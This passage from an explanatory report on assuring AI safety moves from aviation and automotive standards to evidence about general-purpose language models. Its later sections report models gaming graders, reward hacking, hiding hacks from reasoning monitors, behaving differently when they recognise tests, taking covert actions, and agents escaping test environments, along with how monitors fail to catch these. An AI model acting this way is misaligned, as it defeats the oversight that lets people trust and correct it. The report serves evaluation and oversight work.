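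EASA is turning the guidance into regulation. It published a formal proposal on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also drafted a third issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a person present. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August.

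The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, that both US and European regulators could accept. As described in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft covers only components that are trained on labelled examples before delivery and do not learn in use, and only up to Level C. The first vote on the draft, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

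ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024) covers the whole life of an AI component, from safety requirements and data quality to the evidence for a safety argument. It would apply, for example, to the pedestrian detector in a production car. By February 2026, ISO had marked it for revision.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, applies across industries and distinguishes three uses of AI. A safety function may contain AI, as when the detector triggers emergency braking. A conventional safety function may protect people from equipment that AI controls. Engineers may also use AI to develop a safety function. A three-part specification, TS 22440, is to provide requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period for a draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence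 — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

### Does controlled training say anything about failure rates?

European and US regulators emphasise different kinds of evidence. EASA told a conference in September 2026 that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". Under its 2024 guidance, developers must assess the effects of randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and include them in any calculation of risk. The guidance leaves uncertainty from gaps in the data to the learning assurance objectives, so confidence that there are no dangerous gaps depends largely on how well developers did the work those objectives require.

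According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process over the evaluation of the deployed model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them. The two positions are closer than this suggests, because the FAA's list also includes the completeness of the data, and SAE International and EUROCAE describe ED-324, their draft, as performance-based.

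#### A bound from the training data

Learning theory offers one direct route from training to a failure rate. Suppose training selects one network out of M possible ones, using n images drawn at random from the conditions of use. At 99% confidence, the network's error rate in use exceeds its error rate on the training images by at most

√((ln M + ln 100) ÷ 2n).

A network with a million weights, each of which can take 256 values, has M = 256^1,000,000 possible versions, so ln M is about 5.5 million. With a million training images, the margin is √(5.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.7. An error rate can never exceed 1, so a bound with this margin doesn't limit it.

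If the developers had instead kept those million images for testing a finished network, M would be 1 and the margin would be only 0.0015. Theorists have found tighter bounds for some networks, and EASA suggests constraining the training or changing the system if a bound is too loose to be useful. But for a large network, testing currently gives a much tighter bound. Both kinds of bound limit only the average error rate over all inputs, so the miss rate on unlit roads can still be high.

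#### Process evidence as backing

The case for process evidence as backing is much stronger. Suppose the developers train 100 versions of the detector, each with a miss rate just above 0.001. Any one version has a 1% chance of getting through 4,603 test encounters without a miss. If the versions make unrelated errors, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The developers could then present that version's perfect score as evidence, at 99% confidence, that its miss rate is at most 0.001, although no version achieves that rate. An assessor who saw only the score could not detect the error, but the training records would show that the developers had tried 100 versions on the same test. A rule allowing them to run only one version on the final test would have prevented the problem.

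Process evidence can also expose dangers that held-out data cannot. If the team that collected the images never drove in snow, both the training and test images will lack snow, and the omission won't lower the test score. An assessor who finds this gap in the collection records has a reason to keep the car off snowy roads or ask for more tests, but cannot tell from the records how often the detector would fail in snow.

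#### Process evidence as prior confidence

Careful training might still justify some prior confidence, though only that the detector's miss rate is well below the target, since nobody expects the detector to be perfect. Dong and colleagues propose to get this prior confidence from their weighted estimates, which are product evidence, and then combine it with the record of the whole vehicle.

The early approvals do not settle the question. The FAA has agreed on a way to approve a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company described the network's design, its training data and process, and its test results, so the agreement does not show which of these mattered most. The network is also an easier case than a pedestrian detector, because it is Level D, a pilot makes every decision, and engineers can compare its answers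 with those of the conventional algorithm it replaces.

An experiment would be more informative, and it is far more practical here than for conventional software, where it would require hiring many teams of programmers. Researchers could train dozens of detectors, choosing at random which ones get strict data checks and controlled training, and then compare detectors with equal scores on held-out images. If the carefully trained detectors missed fewer pedestrians in cities absent from all the training data, the training process would provide information about failure rates beyond what the test scores provide.

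## General-purpose AI models

Nobody can run that experiment on the largest language models, because they cost so much to train that each company makes only a few. A general-purpose model also has no single job, and its developers cannot list in advance the tasks that people will give it. The same model may answer a medical question and also work as an agent, taking actions such as running programs, to rewrite a company's payroll software.

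### What behavioural evaluations show

A behavioural evaluation tests a trained model by observing its outputs or actions on chosen tasks. Suppose evaluators give a coding agent 10,000 tasks in which it could secretly delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, and it never does. The zero-failure formula then gives an upper bound of 3 deletions per 10,000 tasks at 95% confidence. If customers give the agent a million such tasks a day, 300 secret deletions a day would still be consistent with the result.

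Even this limit holds only if the evaluators' tasks are a random sample of the customers' tasks. Before release there are no customers to sample from, and afterwards people keep inventing new uses. Evaluators also tend to choose tasks that are likely to cause bad behavior, so their sample isn't random. Average rates matter even less when someone is deliberately misusing the model, because a person who wants help with a weapon can rephrase the request until one version works.

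Tests of ability are easier to interpret when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into a test server clearly has that ability, but one that fails may have failed only because it had poor tools or instructions. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic described testing whether its model was capable of sabotage and cautioned that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation.

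Evaluators also need to know why a model misbehaved. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog point out that a model that misses a harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the harm and goes ahead. To tell these apart, they look at what alternatives the model had and whether small changes to the task changed its behaviour. They also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. They treat this text with caution because it may not reflect what led to the action.

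### When a model recognises the test

The shutdown function responds to a pressure reading the same way whether the emergency is real or simulated, but a language model can often tell when it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human baseline was 92%.

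Recognizing a test can also change a model's behavior. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often contained references to possibly being in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear without that awareness.

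In the same year, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report it published with the model, recorded that the model voiced suspicion of a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. That figure excludes any suspicion the model did not voice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) read the internal activity of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found that in some cases it had treated situations as tests without saying so.

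A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an assessor gives a 10% probability to a model having some dangerous tendency. A safe model passes every test. A dangerous one has a chance r of recognising the tests and behaving well in all of them, and if it doesn't recognise them, enough tests will expose it. However many tests the model passes, the assessor's remaining doubt is at least

0.1r ÷ (0.1r + 0.9).

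The doubt never falls below 5.3% if r is 0.5, but it can fall to 0.11% if r is 0.01. More tests of the same kind do not change r, so the assessor needs other evidence about whether the model can recognise the tests and whether it has learned to behave differently in them.

### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity. Their findings are product evidence because they concern the trained model itself, but they don't depend on problems showing up in the model's answers.

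A model's activations are the long lists of numbers it computes while it processes text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, the description has to contain information about the activation.

The training does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative anyway. They checked their case studies with other methods. They also gave the tool to automated auditors investigating a model deliberately trained to misbehave. The auditors could find the problem without seeing the model's training data, so this kind of evidence can sometimes make up for a missing training record.

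A method that takes fewer resources is to train a small program, called a probe, to detect one particular pattern in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the developers did not intend. Probes can detect this signal while the model is working. But researchers can measure how many hacks a probe misses only by testing it on hacks they have identified in some other way, and unidentified hacks may produce different activations.

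*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its original aim of fully understanding how models work because this has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within 18 months. Anthropic bases some of its working monitors on methods that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change of direction a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

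The need for such tools is growing because written reasoning is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In its *Technical primer* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cautions that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

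For now, interpretability is more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. A clear sign that a model is hiding something is a good reason to delay its release. Finding no such sign is weak evidence that the model has no problem until someone measures how often the tools miss one.

### How a training record changes the reading of a test

A training record documents the data, objectives, rewards and incidents in a model's training. Suppose a monitor reads the written reasoning of two coding agents and rarely finds either discussing a shortcut. The first agent's developers never scored its reasoning during training, but the second agent's developers penalised it whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut. The result is reassuring about the first agent, but the second may have learned not to write about its shortcuts. The assessor can't tell from the monitor's count which explanation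 is right.

Google accidentally produced a case like the second one. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

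The table shows what this means per 100 hacks at the start of the run, assuming total hacks also rose by 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks that the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks that it does not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

There were more hacks than before, and the number that went unmentioned had roughly quadrupled. An assessor who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

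Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop. There was only one small run of each kind, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

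Because the penalty was an accident, a document describing how Google meant to train the model would have been wrong on the point that mattered. An assessor needs logs of what the grader actually received and scored. Those logs could show that the reasoning was suspect, but not how many hacks it left out. Google had to examine the solutions to count the omitted hacks.

### Training and the grader's preferences

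A model can also learn to give graders what they seem to want even when no one scores its reasoning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, for example, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a version of o3 from late in its training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray text about a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

To measure this tendency, they made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain way of writing loops in a program and that users prefer another. The other copy read the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

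grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy uses it).

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the users' preference has a negative gap. Comparing copies with opposite beliefs rules out the simpler explanation that reading about a style makes any model use it more.

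The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The grader gap tended to grow over training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed fairly flat. As a check, they measured a model that others had trained to reward hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The same pattern appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then received a task it could not complete without that tool. For the late version of o3, keeping the promise depended much more on whether the invented articles had described the grader as rewarding honesty. A high score on such a test may therefore show only that the model expects the grader to reward honesty.

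These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The effect may not be universal either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Researchers at Google DeepMind traced most of Gemini's safety-related properties to earlier stages, in which the model learns from large amounts of text and then imitates example answers. They warn that this may not hold for other models or for later versions of Gemini. An assessor cannot assume that one stage of training matters most, so the training record has to cover every stage.

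Assessors mostly lack a theory of which features of training to worry about. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in every environment, such as finding out what the grader rewards. Developers usually regard variety as a strength, and for the pedestrian detector it was one. If the prediction holds for the largest models, assessors will have to treat variety as a possible warning sign as well.

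A record of a model's training data can fail to reveal that the model is unsafe. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Safety cases and risk reports

AI companies have begun to publish arguments that combine these kinds of evidence. Some try to avoid assumptions about a model's goals. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a model cannot do severe harm by scheming (secretly working against its developers) unless it can evade oversight and understand its own situation. They built 16 tests of these abilities, and no model they tested had them to a worrying degree. The argument no longer holds once models pass the tests, and it requires confidence that a failing model did its best.

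Google now uses a broader mixture of evidence. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes sections on training, monitoring, outside testing and the model's alignment, and lists the key assumptions behind the assessment of losing control of the model. Dragan and Popa report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The second finding makes the first a little less reassuring, because a model that sometimes games its grading might also behave well in a safety test just to score well.

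In its pilot report, Anthropic went further by considering whether deception could have distorted its own evidence. It claimed that its model lacked consistent dangerous goals, based mainly on an alignment audit, in which investigators look for bad behaviour in a wide range of situations.

| Evidence about possible deception | Kind | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The model's limited ability to reason subtly about evaluations | Product | It could not have kept up an act |
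| Trials on models with deliberately planted flaws | Backing | The investigators can find such flaws |
| Continuity after release | Product | The model behaves the same way in real use |
| Checks for evaluation material in the training data | Process | The model had not learned about the tests in advance |
| Reward hacking and training methods | Process | Whether training gave the model a reason to hide bad behaviour |

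If an assessor starts with a 10% doubt, the formula above gives a final doubt below 1% only if r is below about 0.09. The five items of evidence must therefore show that a dangerous model would have had less than a one in eleven chance of recognising the audit and hiding its tendencies throughout.

The model's limited ability is probably the strongest evidence, since a model that reasons clumsily about tests is unlikely to fool skilled investigators for long. But this evidence applies only to one model in 2025. Later Claude models recognise tests without saying so and solve harder problems without written reasoning, so Anthropic would have to show again that each of them is limited in this way, much as a new version of a program needs its own service history.

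Finding planted flaws in trials does not establish that the same methods would find flaws that arise by themselves in training, which may be harder to detect. Consistent behaviour after release is better evidence because real users are not running a test, but it comes too late to support the decision to release the model. It is also weak evidence about behaviour that appears only in rare situations.

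Only the two process items bear on why a model would put on an act. If nothing in training rewarded concealment, r should be lower. If the model often got away with reward hacking, both r and the initial 10% should be higher. The assessor would again need to see logs, since the developers of the Gemini run had not intended to put any pressure on the reasoning.

The items are also less independent than they look. Investigators are likely to judge how a model reasons about tests, and whether it is hacking its rewards, partly by reading what it writes. If its written reasoning is misleading, several of the items weaken together, just as both parts of the case for the shutdown function failed if the pressure rose faster than expected. Evidence from activations is valuable here mainly because it does not depend on what the model writes.

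Anthropic's argument is therefore reasonable for a model with limited ability to deceive, and the argument's structure makes its weak points easy to find. For today's models, it depends much more on interpretability and the training record than it did in 2025.

### What the European rules ask for

Most of this evidence is voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act makes some of it compulsory. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have further duties, and the Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in more detail how developers can meet these duties. The table sorts the main requirements.

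| Requirement | Where it comes from | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the training methods, the main design choices, and where the data came from | AI Act | Process |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | AI Act, for systemic risk | Product |
| Track and report serious incidents | AI Act, for systemic risk | Product |
| Set out in advance how the company will judge whether a risk is acceptable, and who is responsible | Code | Process |
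| Elicit the model's full abilities and guard against deliberate underperformance in tests | Code | Backing |
| Use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions | Code | Backing |

The European rules call for both kinds of evidence, and the Code also covers models that underperform on purpose. But the rules do less to connect the two kinds of evidence. A developer could describe its training methods accurately in general terms and leave out an accident like Google's, because the Act does not specifically require logs of what a grader scored. The Commission can request the documentation, but its staff would have to know what to look for.

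The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

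By mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Even if they are right, the companies must still document how they trained the models they release.
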